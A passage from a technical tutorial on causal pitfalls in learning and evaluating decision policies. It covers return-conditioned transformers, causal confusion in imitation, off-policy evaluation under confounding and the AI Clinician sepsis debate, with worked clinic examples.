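These simulations use very simple models, so they can't show how often a current language-model agent makes the error. The argument applies most directly to a model that has learned only from other people's records. If developers also train the model by reinforcement learning on its own interactions, it gets data in which it chose its actions without access to the hidden facts. How well this corrects the habits it learned from those records is an empirical question.

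### Asking for a high return

Some programs learn to act by predicting acts from outcomes. Decision Transformer, a sequence model from 2021, learns $P(a\mid s,R)$, the probability of an act $a$ given the current state $s$ and the return $R$, the total reward that followed. To use it, an operator specifies a high return, and the program takes the acts it predicts would precede that return.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show why this fails when chance affects the outcome. By Bayes' rule,

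$$P(a\mid s,R)\propto \beta(a\mid s)\,P(R\mid s,a)$$

where $\beta$ is the behaviour policy. An act scores well if people often took it and it sometimes produced the return. What happened on the other occasions doesn't count.

In their worked example, the behaviour policy chooses equally often among a safe act and two gambles:

| Act | Chance of a return of exactly 1 | Average return | Share of episodes with a return of 1 |
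|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| First gamble | 1/2 | −2.5 | 1/3 |
| Second gamble | 0 | −5 | 0 |

A program asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the first gamble a third of the time. Its average return is $\tfrac23\times 1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)=-0.17$, although the safe act always returns 1. If the records contained nine times as many first gambles as safe acts, the average would fall to −1.86.

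The data in this example have no confounding, and the clinic would have the same problem even if its doctors had tossed a coin to decide each patient's treatment. Because the drug costs 5, only patients who recover without it achieve the highest possible return, 100. A program asked for 100 would never prescribe the drug, and would get 55 on average instead of 60. Ortega and colleagues regard choosing a goal as another act that the program mistakes for evidence. Asking for a return of 100 does not make the next patient more likely to recover without the drug.

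Paster and colleagues prove that a program of this kind reliably achieves a goal $z$ if and only if knowing that an episode achieved $z$ wouldn't help anyone predict how the environment responded to the acts:

$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z)=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

A high return usually fails this test when it depends partly on luck. In a deterministic environment, any goal passes, since repeating the same actions produces the same result. Many standard benchmarks were nearly deterministic, which hid the problem.

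The proposed fix, ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of a cluster of episodes. A neural network assigns the clusters and is penalized if an episode's cluster helps a second network predict the environment's next state. ESPER then trains a policy on the averages. In the gamble, each act can form its own cluster, with an average return of 1, −2.5 or −5. A policy asked for a return of 1 then chooses only the safe act.

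They tested it on the gamble and on two games, Connect Four and a shortened version of the tile puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to defend the rightmost column 20% of the time, and half of the data came from a player who played only there. The table shows the best average return each method achieved, out of a maximum of 1. Conservative Q-Learning estimates the value of each act directly.

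| Task | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Conservative Q-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Increasing the data twentyfold, to 5 million steps, did not improve return conditioning. ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its training can be unstable. An earlier version of the proof contained an error, which Yang and colleagues showed with a counterexample. The corrected guarantee requires a policy that can use the whole history.

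Averaging out luck doesn't remove confounding. If the clinic used its original records without severity, and ESPER put treated and untreated patients in separate clusters, the labels would be 51 for treated patients and 70 for untreated patients, so the program would still withhold the drug.

### Causal confusion in imitation

An imitator can go wrong even when its inputs include everything the expert used. Behavioural cloning trains a program to predict an expert's act from the current observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the demonstrations, the light predicts braking very well, because a driver who has just braked is usually still braking. Once the program is driving, the light shows only whether the program itself has just braked. A program that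 has learned to brake only when the light is on will never start braking.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained identical networks on the same demonstrations of two control tasks and three Atari games, with and without the previous action as an extra input. All the networks predicted new demonstrations almost perfectly. But the networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others when in control, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert better but played worse.

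They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, who gave one of two otherwise identical networks the car's past positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic settings. The pattern fits their explanation, but the collision counts varied widely between trials, and the comparison does not separate the effect of copying past actions from other ways history could hurt performance.

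De Haan and colleagues' solution is to find out which inputs cause the expert's acts. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, so that $n$ inputs give $2^n$ candidate policies. Then they either try some of these policies and record the total reward, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree. Within tens of episodes on the two control tasks, trying policies brought rewards close to those of a network without the extra input. Asking the expert was less successful and did not work on the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from distractions, and performance fell when they mixed the inputs of one task together.

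Later methods have weaker requirements. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading input themselves. It focuses on programs that copy the previous action, and trains them without access to the environment. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to find misleading inputs, and prove that under certain assumptions their method never removes an input that influences the expert.

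### When can an imitator match an expert who sees more?

Removing misleading inputs can't help if the expert relied on something that the imitator never sees. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider a program that learns to drive from drone footage, which doesn't show the tail lights of the car in front. In their small numerical model, the human driver uses the tail light and always scores 1. Whatever the footage shows, the tail light is equally likely to be on or off, and a program that perfectly copies the driver's visible behaviour scores 0.5.

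An expert's performance is imitable if the observational distribution determines a policy $\pi$ with $P(y\mid do(\pi))=P(y)$ in every model with the given graph. The records need not include the reward $y$. Performance is imitable if and only if some set $Z$ of the imitator's permitted inputs blocks every back-door path from the act $x$ to the reward. The imitator should then draw its acts from $P(x\mid z)$. Among cases with the same $z$, the expert's act carried no information about the reward beyond its effect, so the imitator matches the expert's performance by drawing acts at random in the same proportions.

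The clinic's doctors averaged a utility of 60.5. An imitator that can't see severity would give the drug to a random half of the patients and get 57.5, which is worse than treating everyone. If the doctors had used only the test result, and the imitator could see it too, it would match them exactly.

Extra inputs can also make an imitator worse. In a simulated driving task, the imitator could also see whether a car on the left was braking. This variable was a collider between the unseen tail light and the weather, which affected the reward. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each imitator's distribution of rewards and the expert's. It was 0.002 for an imitator that ignored the left-hand car and 0.294 for one that used it.

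Imitability and identifiability are separate questions. The front-door formula identifies the effect of the clinic's second drug, but the clinic's graph doesn't guarantee that an imitator can match the doctors. An imitator can match them with the clinic's numbers, because half of the doctors' patients recovered, and giving the drug to a random half of patients also produces a recovery rate of $0.5\times 0.58+0.5\times 0.42=0.50$. A decision maker who has those figures should prescribe the drug to everyone instead of imitating the doctors, because that raises the recovery rate to 0.58. When the graph doesn't guarantee a match, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm looks for one in the data.

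*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the approach to sequences of acts. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) also allows for noise that neither the imitator nor the expert can see. It uses earlier parts of each trajectory as instruments, and reports better results than previous causal methods on simulated control tasks.

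### Environments that respond to the policy

All these imitators infer too much from an act. A learner can also err by overlooking something its policy influences. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, gives the example of a self-driving car that is always careful. On a single day, careful driving prevents accidents and adds little travel time. But once other drivers know that cars of this type are timid, they cut in front of them more often. The transition probabilities and rewards then depend on the policy $\pi$ as well as on the act, which an ordinary MDP does not allow.

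The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone may take either a closed box or both that box and a visible sum of money. A predictor has filled the closed box only if it expected her to leave the visible money. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the policy but not the act. Let $p$ be the policy's probability of taking one box. The average rewards are

$$q_\pi(\text{one box})=10p,\qquad q_\pi(\text{both boxes})=10p+5$$

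Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. But if the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the policy's overall value is $p\times 10p+(1-p)(10p+5)=5+5p$, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate the value of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the limit must be ratifiable, meaning that every act the policy takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner ends up with 5 instead of 10.

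A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy, but the learner may not reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller must choose between two cities, and Death knows the traveller's policy. Avoiding Death is worth 10 and meeting him is worth 0. Going to Damascus with probability $p$ gives an average of $20p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=\tfrac12$, the only ratifiable policy. A learner that usually takes the act with the highest estimated value, and explores less and less, can't settle there because it always strongly favours one city. Death then makes that city look worse, and the learner switches to the other.

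A softmax learner, which gives acts with similar estimates similar probabilities, can converge in such cases. In a variant of the problem, it usually found the best mixture if its randomness decreased slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also construct an environment in which it almost surely never converges, because its policy moves away from the only ratifiable one whenever it gets close. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where losing costs 10 and winning earns 1, simulated learners that mostly took the highest-rated act kept cycling between moves, and the cycles grew longer. Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that the long-run frequency of each move never settles either.

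By contrast, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen report in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that unmodified learning algorithms reached the expected-utility-maximising solution to Newcomb's problem. The results may differ because the versions of the problem differ. Bell and colleagues note that the problem becomes an ordinary MDP if the predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably.

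*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that neither causal nor evidential decision theory accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. That seems too strong for Bell and colleagues' version, at least if the agent sets its policy before the predictor examines it. An analyst can then make the policy the decision node, with one arrow to the act and another to the prediction. The causal expected utility of a policy is $5+5p$, so the best policy is to take one box. A learner could find this policy by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single acts, though Bell and colleagues say it is unclear how practical this would be.

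## Can a new policy be evaluated from logged decisions?

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a target policy from records of decisions made under a different policy, called the behaviour policy. A hospital can use it to compare treatment policies before trying any of them on patients. For example, the clinic could estimate how well "treat everyone" would work, even though its doctors treated only half of their patients.

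### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling keeps the cases in which the doctors did what the target policy would have done, and gives the rarer ones more weight. Let $\beta$ be the behaviour policy, $\pi$ the target policy and $y$ the outcome. If the records include severity $s$, then

$$E_\pi[Y]=\sum_{s,a,y}P(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(y\mid s,a)\,y=\sum_{s,a,y}P(s)\,\beta(a\mid s)\,P(y\mid s,a)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\,y$$

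The right-hand side is the average of $\rho Y$ in the records, where $\rho=\pi(a\mid s)/\beta(a\mid s)$ is the importance weight. Dividing by $\beta$ requires overlap. Using the same $P(y\mid s,a)$ for both policies requires that no hidden variable affect both treatment and recovery.

To evaluate "treat everyone", the analyst gives untreated patients a weight of zero. Doctors treated 80% of severe patients, so each treated severe patient counts $1/0.8=1.25$ times. Each treated mild patient counts $1/0.2=5$ times. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 treated severe patients and 80 treated mild ones recovered, so the estimate is

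$$\frac{200\times 1.25+80\times 5}{1000}=0.65$$

For a sequence of acts, the weight is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose that every patient attends for several months, that severity varies independently from month to month, and that the doctors prescribe as before. Only patients who took the drug every month now count towards "always treat":

| Months | Patients treated every month | Largest possible weight | Effective number out of 1 million patients |
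|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 | 320,000 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 3,125 | 3,355 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9,765,625 | 11 |

The last column is a million divided by the average squared weight, a common rule of thumb for how many unweighted records would be equally informative. The average squared weight is $3.125^H$ after $H$ months, so the data quickly become useless as $H$ grows.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe two common ways to reduce this variance. Step-wise importance sampling weights each reward only by the acts that came before it or produced it, since later acts can't affect it. Weighted importance sampling divides the estimate by the average weight in the sample, which introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow. Neither helps much if the only reward comes at the end and almost no records match the target policy.

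### Predicting values instead

An analyst can avoid multiplying weights by estimating the value function. In fitted Q-evaluation, she trains a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ to predict

$$r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

from the state and act, where $r$ is the logged reward and $s'$ the next state. She starts at the last step and works backwards, or repeats the fit until the predictions settle. The estimates vary much less from sample to sample than those of importance sampling, but they are biased if the model can't represent the true values. Jiang and Li stress that the data generally don't reveal how large this bias is. A model that gave severe and mild patients the same predicted recovery rate would put the clinic's rate at 0.56 under "treat everyone", however many records it had.

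Doubly robust estimators use weights to correct the model's errors. For a single decision, the estimate is the average of

$$\hat V(s)+\rho\,\big(r-\hat Q(s,a)\big)$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the model's prediction for the target policy. Take the model that predicts 0.56 for every treated patient. It overestimates the recovery rate of treated severe patients by 0.06 and underestimates that of treated mild ones by 0.24. The average correction is

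$$\frac{400\times1.25\times(-0.06)+100\times5\times0.24}{1000}=0.09$$

which brings the estimate to 0.65. The estimate is also right if the model is correct but the weights are wrong. An analyst who thought that the doctors had tossed a coin would give every treated patient a weight of 2. With correct predictions of 0.5 and 0.8, the errors would average zero in each group and the estimate would still be 0.65. If she got both the model and the weights wrong in these ways, the estimate would be 0.56.

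Jiang and Li extended the method to sequences by applying the correction at every step:

$$V_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\,\big(r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

A good model makes the corrections small, but even a perfect model leaves the variance that comes from random rewards and transitions, which the weights still magnify. Jiang and Li prove that in certain cases no unbiased estimator could have lower variance, so part of the difficulty with long horizons comes from the problem itself.

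One way around this is to assume that the process is an MDP in the recorded state, and to weight states instead of histories. The state-density ratio $w(s)$ is the long-run share of time spent in state $s$ under the target policy, divided by its share in the records. Suppose patients with a chronic illness are either stable or unstable each month, and doctors toss a coin to decide whether to give a drug. A patient will be stable next month with probability 0.8 if she takes the drug and 0.4 if she doesn't, whatever her current state. Patients in the records are therefore stable 60% of the time. If the target policy is to always give the drug, they would be stable 80% of the time under it, so $w=0.8/0.6=4/3$ for the stable state and $0.2/0.4=1/2$ for the unstable one.

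The analyst can't observe the 80% directly. She finds $w$ from the requirement that the flow of patients into each state $k$ match the time spent there:

$$w(k)=E\Big[w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\,\Big|\,s'=k\Big],\qquad E[w(s)]=1$$

No weight on a monthly transition exceeds $2\times 4/3$, however long the process runs. But the analyst must have the right state and a good estimate of $w$, and the behaviour policy must visit every state that the target policy would. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines the density ratio with an estimated value function, and its estimates can be accurate if either one is accurate.

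### When the records omit a confounder

All these methods give wrong answers if the doctors relied on something missing from the records. If severity is unrecorded, the clinic's doctors appear to have treated every patient with probability 0.5. Every treated patient then has a weight of 2, and the estimate is 0.56 instead of 0.65. Without any assumption about the doctors, the bounds are 0.28 and 0.78. An analyst can narrow them by assuming a limit on how strongly the hidden variable influenced treatment.

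The marginal sensitivity model, which Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, apply to sequences, sets that limit with a number $\Gamma\ge 1$. Let $e$ be the nominal probability of an act, which the records show, and let $e_u$ be its true probability given the hidden variable. The model requires

$$\frac1\Gamma\ \le\ \frac{e_u/(1-e_u)}{e/(1-e)}\ \le\ \Gamma$$

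In the clinic, the nominal odds of treatment are 1. The true odds are $0.8/0.2=4$ for severe patients and $1/4$ for mild ones, so the smallest correct limit is $\Gamma=4$. The model confines each patient's correct weight to the range

$$1+\frac1\Gamma\Big(\frac1e-1\Big)\ \le\ \frac1{e_u}\ \le\ 1+\Gamma\Big(\frac1e-1\Big)$$

which is 1.25 to 5 here. (Kallus and Zhou's paper prints these two limits the wrong way round.)

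Of 1,000 patients, 500 took the drug, and 280 of them recovered. The weights of these 500 must add up to 1,000 because they stand for all the patients. For the lower bound, the analyst gives the 280 who recovered the smallest weight, 1.25, so the recovery rate is $280\times1.25/1000=0.35$. The other 220 share the remaining weight of 650, or about 2.95 each, which is allowed. For the upper bound, she gives the smallest weight to the 220 instead. They then make up 27.5% of the total, so the recovery rate is 0.725.

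The same calculation for withholding the drug gives a recovery rate between 0.4375 and 0.8125. The expected utility is between 30 and 67.5 for prescribing and between 43.75 and 81.25 for withholding. These ranges overlap, so at $\Gamma=4$ the analyst can't determine from the records which act is better. If she assumed less confounding, with $\Gamma$ below about 1.68, the ranges wouldn't overlap and she would conclude that withholding is better, although prescribing is the better act. She can't determine which $\Gamma$ to use from the data, so she has to ask people who know how the doctors decided.

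### How the bounds grow over time

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show how a little confounding at each step can add up. In a version of their example, a hidden coin toss determines whether a person's outcome is good or bad, and their actions have no effect on it. At every step, people who will have a good outcome choose act A with probability 0.55, and the others choose it with probability 0.45. Among people who chose A every time, 88% have good outcomes after ten steps and 98% after twenty. Importance sampling gives these percentages as the value of always choosing A, but the correct value is 50%.

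Bounds that allow for such confounding widen quickly as the number of months grows, until they are useless. Suppose the clinic judges success once, after $T$ months, and applies the limit $\Gamma=4$ to every month. The weight of a patient who took the drug throughout has a nominal value of $2^T$ but can then range from $1.25^T$ to $5^T$. The previous calculation now gives an interval of width $1-0.625^T$ for the success rate, which is 0.375 after one month, 0.76 after three and 0.99 after ten.

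Namkoong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a hidden variable influenced only one decision. They argue that this is plausible for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient's undiagnosed heart failure may delay the diagnosis and the first antibiotics, while later treatment mostly follows protocols based on recorded measurements. Their limit applies to the ratio between the odds of treatment at two values of the hidden variable, rather than between the odds at one value and the nominal odds, so the clinic's figure of 4 would be 16 on their scale.

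Namkoong and colleagues tested their method in a sepsis simulator with 1,440 patient states and eight treatment combinations. They compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. The true confounding level was 5. By simply rescaling the weights, an analyst could show that antibiotics were better only when assuming a level below 1.75, but with the tighter bounds, the analyst could show this for assumed levels up to 5.6. Too little overlap between the logged and evaluated policies became a problem beyond about ten steps, even though later decisions had no confounding.

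Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every step, but assume that earlier acts don't influence the hidden variable and that the ratio $w(s)$ is the same for every value of that variable. They bound this ratio directly and so never multiply weights over time. In the chronic illness example, suppose the doctors' choices may have depended on a hidden variable drawn afresh each month, with $\Gamma=4$. Patients who always took the drug would then be stable between 0.5 and 0.875 of the time, whether the horizon is one month or a thousand. Kallus and Zhou prove their bounds are sharp, meaning that the data and assumptions allow every value between them. Computing the bounds exactly is hard unless the state space is small.

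Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, build the worst case into the Bellman equation. At each step the least favourable weights have a simple formula, so an analyst can still use fitted Q-evaluation. Take the clinic with monthly visits, where a patient who is still ill comes back with probability one half. If the monthly recovery rate under a policy is $p$ and the drug's monthly cost is $c$, then $V=100p-c+0.5(1-p)V$, and putting in the bounds on $p$ gives:

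| | Monthly recovery rate | Bounds on the policy's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prescribe | 0.35 to 0.725 | 44.4 to 78.3 | 72.7 |
| Never prescribe | 0.4375 to 0.8125 | 60.9 to 89.7 | 71.0 |

These bounds still don't identify the better policy, but Bruns-Smith and Zhou show how an agent that goes on to experiment can use bounds from old records to rule out values before its first trial. If severity persisted from month to month, neither their method nor Kallus and Zhou's would be safe to use in this form.

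### Proxies for a hidden state

Persistent hidden states are the usual case in a POMDP, and there an analyst may be able to use observations as proxies. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit took this approach in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019), drawing on earlier work about proxies for a single treatment. Bennett and Kallus developed it further in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using two kinds of "bridge function". One, $h$, stands in for the value function that the analyst would have estimated had she seen the hidden state. The clinic used such a function when it recovered the rate of 0.65 from test results and ambulance arrivals. The other, $q$, stands in for the importance weights. With proxies $W$ and $Z$, it must satisfy

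$$E[q(Z,a)\mid W=w,\,A=a]=\frac{1}{P(a\mid w)}$$

In the clinic, let $W$ be the test result, which the doctors ignored, and $Z$ how the patient arrived. Of treated patients with a positive test, 57.4% came by ambulance, and the clinic treated 69.1% of all patients with a positive test. This gives one equation, $0.574\,q_{\text{amb}}+0.426\,q_{\text{other}}=1.447$. Patients with a negative test give another, $0.267\,q_{\text{amb}}+0.733\,q_{\text{other}}=3.75$. The solution is $q_{\text{amb}}=-1.75$ and $q_{\text{other}}=5.75$. Among treated patients who recovered, 128 came by ambulance and 152 did not, so

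$$\frac{128\times(-1.75)+152\times5.75}{1000}=0.65$$

The weights are correct on average at each severity level, even though one of them is negative. Severe patients, 60% of whom come by ambulance, get an average weight of 1.25. Mild patients, 10% of whom come by ambulance, get an average weight of 5. The analyst would have used these averages as the weights if she had known each patient's severity.

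For a sequence, the analyst finds a pair of bridge functions at each step. Bennett and Kallus combine them as a doubly robust estimator combines a model and weights, starting from the value that $h$ predicts and adding $q$ times the prediction error. An earlier observation can serve as one proxy and the current one as the other. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022) points out that using the current observation this way requires the proxies to capture everything in the hidden state. Its method instead uses a separate variable that is related to the reward but unaffected by the act. This also lets it evaluate policies that randomise, whereas Bennett and Kallus consider only deterministic ones.

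The completeness condition now has to hold at every step, and as with a single decision, the data can't confirm that it does. Weak proxies are a problem even when completeness holds. If 20% of severe patients and 15% of mild ones came by ambulance, the weights would be $-58.75$ and $16.25$, and small errors in the recorded percentages would produce large errors in the estimate.

### The AI Clinician

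*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), a well-known attempt to evaluate a medical policy from records, shows how these problems interact. It reported that a policy learned from hospital data had a reliably higher estimated value than doctors' own treatment. The policy chose doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

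The team used 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston and divided each patient's record into four-hour steps. An algorithm grouped the measurements at each step into 750 states, and five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible acts. Surviving for 90 days earned a reward of 100 and dying earned −100. The team estimated the transition probabilities, leaving out transitions that appeared fewer than five times, and solved the MDP. They did this 500 times with different groupings, used weighted importance sampling on held-out patients to estimate each policy's value, and chose the policy with the highest lower confidence limit.

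They then evaluated that policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, where the reward depended on survival to discharge. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%, and less fluid on average. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones.

That last comparison isn't evidence of benefit by itself, because doctors may depart from the usual dose when a patient is unusually ill. The importance-sampling estimate can be dominated by a few records in which the doctor's choices closely match the policy's. To avoid giving most records a weight of zero, the team assumed that the policy would follow its own recommendation 99% of the time. If the other 24 acts share the remaining 1% equally, a single disagreement with the doctor reduces the policy's probability for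 that step by a factor of more than 2,000. These reductions multiply across steps, and patients in the Boston data had about 14 steps on average.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, had already described this difficulty in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). Using data on 19,275 sepsis patients from the same database, they found that unweighted estimators had a variance many orders of magnitude larger than the possible range of values. A weighted doubly robust estimator seemed to favour the learned policy over the doctors, but the advantage disappeared under weighted importance sampling without a model. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option with almost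 no data. The policies also depended on how patients were grouped. When the same grouping algorithm for 100 states was rerun from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices.

Gottesman and colleagues also give a rough formula for converting a policy's value $V$ into mortality $m$: $V\approx\gamma^{T}(100-200m)$, where $T$ is the number of steps for each patient. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99 and 14 steps, the doctors' value of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. The policy's value of 84.5 corresponds to about 1%. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to prevent nearly all deaths from sepsis, so the estimate is probably much too high.

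Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, saw another warning sign in the published result that a policy of never giving either treatment also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that, under importance sampling, a policy can avoid being penalized for difficult cases by acting differently from the doctors. They also objected to the four-hour steps, because a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover on vasopressors within one step, and the drug may then appear to have been given to a patient with normal pressure. In their partial replication, with 5,366 patients and one-hour steps, the learned policy recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

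In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that one patient's record from a different model and a much smaller group proved nothing about their model. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They explained that the method evaluates the no-treatment policy only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not share this bias because it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave. They also emphasised that the system was a proof of concept that needed prospective testing.

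The reply is convincing about the replication but less convincing about the estimate. Reweighting would have corrected for the better health of untreated patients if the 750 states had captured how ill patients were and if some patients in every state had gone untreated. It didn't, which suggests hidden confounding, poor overlap or both, and either could also distort the estimated value of a policy that recommends more drugs. However, Jeter and colleagues' objection to importance sampling is too general, because ignoring cases where the policies differ causes no bias when the weights are correct and there are enough matching cases.

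Later work has examined the system's safety and how doctors respond to its advice. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards and used them to assess the system's safety. In a hospital the system would only advise, so its effect would depend on what doctors did with the advice. The 2018 estimate assumed that they would nearly always follow it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's suggestions changed doctors' prescriptions, but this kind of experiment does not measure whether patients survive. A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, concludes that most of the evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment is still retrospective,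 and that unsupervised use would require stronger evidence.

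## Which experiments does a decision maker need?

When a decision maker can't tell from records which act is better, she can run an experiment. Experiments cost money and can harm people, so she needs to know which ones would improve her decision.

### Graphs that fit the same records

The first section described two clinics with identical records. In the severity-first clinic, doctors look at severity before they prescribe, and the drug is worth giving. In the drug-first clinic, the drug makes patients severely ill, and withholding it is better.

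The two clinics' graphs are Markov equivalent, which means that they imply the same conditional independences. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded colliders, which are colliders whose two parents are not joined to each other. Passive data can't distinguish equivalent graphs unless the analyst assumes something more, such as a particular form for the noise. Three variables allow 25 DAGs:

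| Arrows in the true graph | Number of such graphs | Graphs left standing by the independences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 2 |
| Two, meeting at a collider | 3 | 1 |
| Two, without a collider | 9 | 3 |
| Three | 6 | 6 |

Both clinics belong in the last row. Recovery happens last, which rules out four of the six graphs. The other two differ only in the direction of the arrow between severity and treatment.

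Randomising treatment reveals that direction, because it removes any arrow from severity to treatment. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones would then be severe in the severity-first clinic, compared with 80% and 20% respectively in the drug-first clinic.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) works through a three-variable example with the same arrows as the severity-first clinic, without using any information about time. In the clinic's terms, randomising treatment makes it independent of severity, while both stay associated with recovery. Recovery must therefore be a collider, with arrows from both. The experiment can't show whether severity normally affects treatment, because randomisation would have cut that arrow. The paper's next experiment randomises severity, and treatment responds.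 A clinic couldn't randomise its patients' severity, but here it can answer the same question from its old records. Severity and treatment are associated in those records, and the trial has already ruled out an arrow from treatment to severity.

### How many experiments reveal the whole graph?

What an experiment shows about a pair of variables depends on how many of the two it randomises. If it randomises one, the analyst learns whether that variable directly affects the other. If it randomises neither, she learns whether an arrow joins them but perhaps not its direction. If it randomises both, she learns nothing about that pair.

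Eberhardt and colleagues use this to design efficient experiments. Suppose there are eight variables, each with a different three-digit binary label from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, some experiment randomises exactly one of the two. All three experiments cut the incoming arrows of the variable labelled 111, so the analyst adds a fourth round, which is purely observational, to find which variables it is joined to.

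The numbers of experiments that are always enough, and that the worst case requires, are:

| Variables | One randomised at a time | Up to four at a time | Any number at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 7 | 5 |
| 64 | 63 | 31 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 511 | 11 |

For $N$ variables, the number of experiments is $N-1$ if each experiment intervenes on one variable and $\lfloor\log_2 N\rfloor+1$ if it can intervene on any number. If each experiment can intervene on at most $k$ variables, with $k$ below $N/2$, the number is $(N/k-1)+\frac{N}{2k}\log_2 k$, rounded up where necessary.

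These bounds assume no hidden common causes, feedback loops or selection bias, and that the analyst knows every independence exactly. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the independences from samples, so a weak effect can look like a missing arrow. The worst case is a graph that joins every pair of variables, and sparser graphs can need fewer experiments.

### Learning enough to act

A randomised trial of the drug can directly estimate the recovery rate under each act, so the clinic doesn't need the whole graph to choose a treatment.

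Learning the graph can even be worthless. If the drug cost more than 10 units, the doctor would do better to withhold it in both clinics, so finding out which clinic she was in would not change her decision.

Bayesian experimental design starts from a probability distribution over the possibilities and compares experiments by their expected results. In one common version, the best experiment is the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. In a decision-directed version, it is the one that most improves the expected utility of the choice that follows, after subtracting the experiment's cost.

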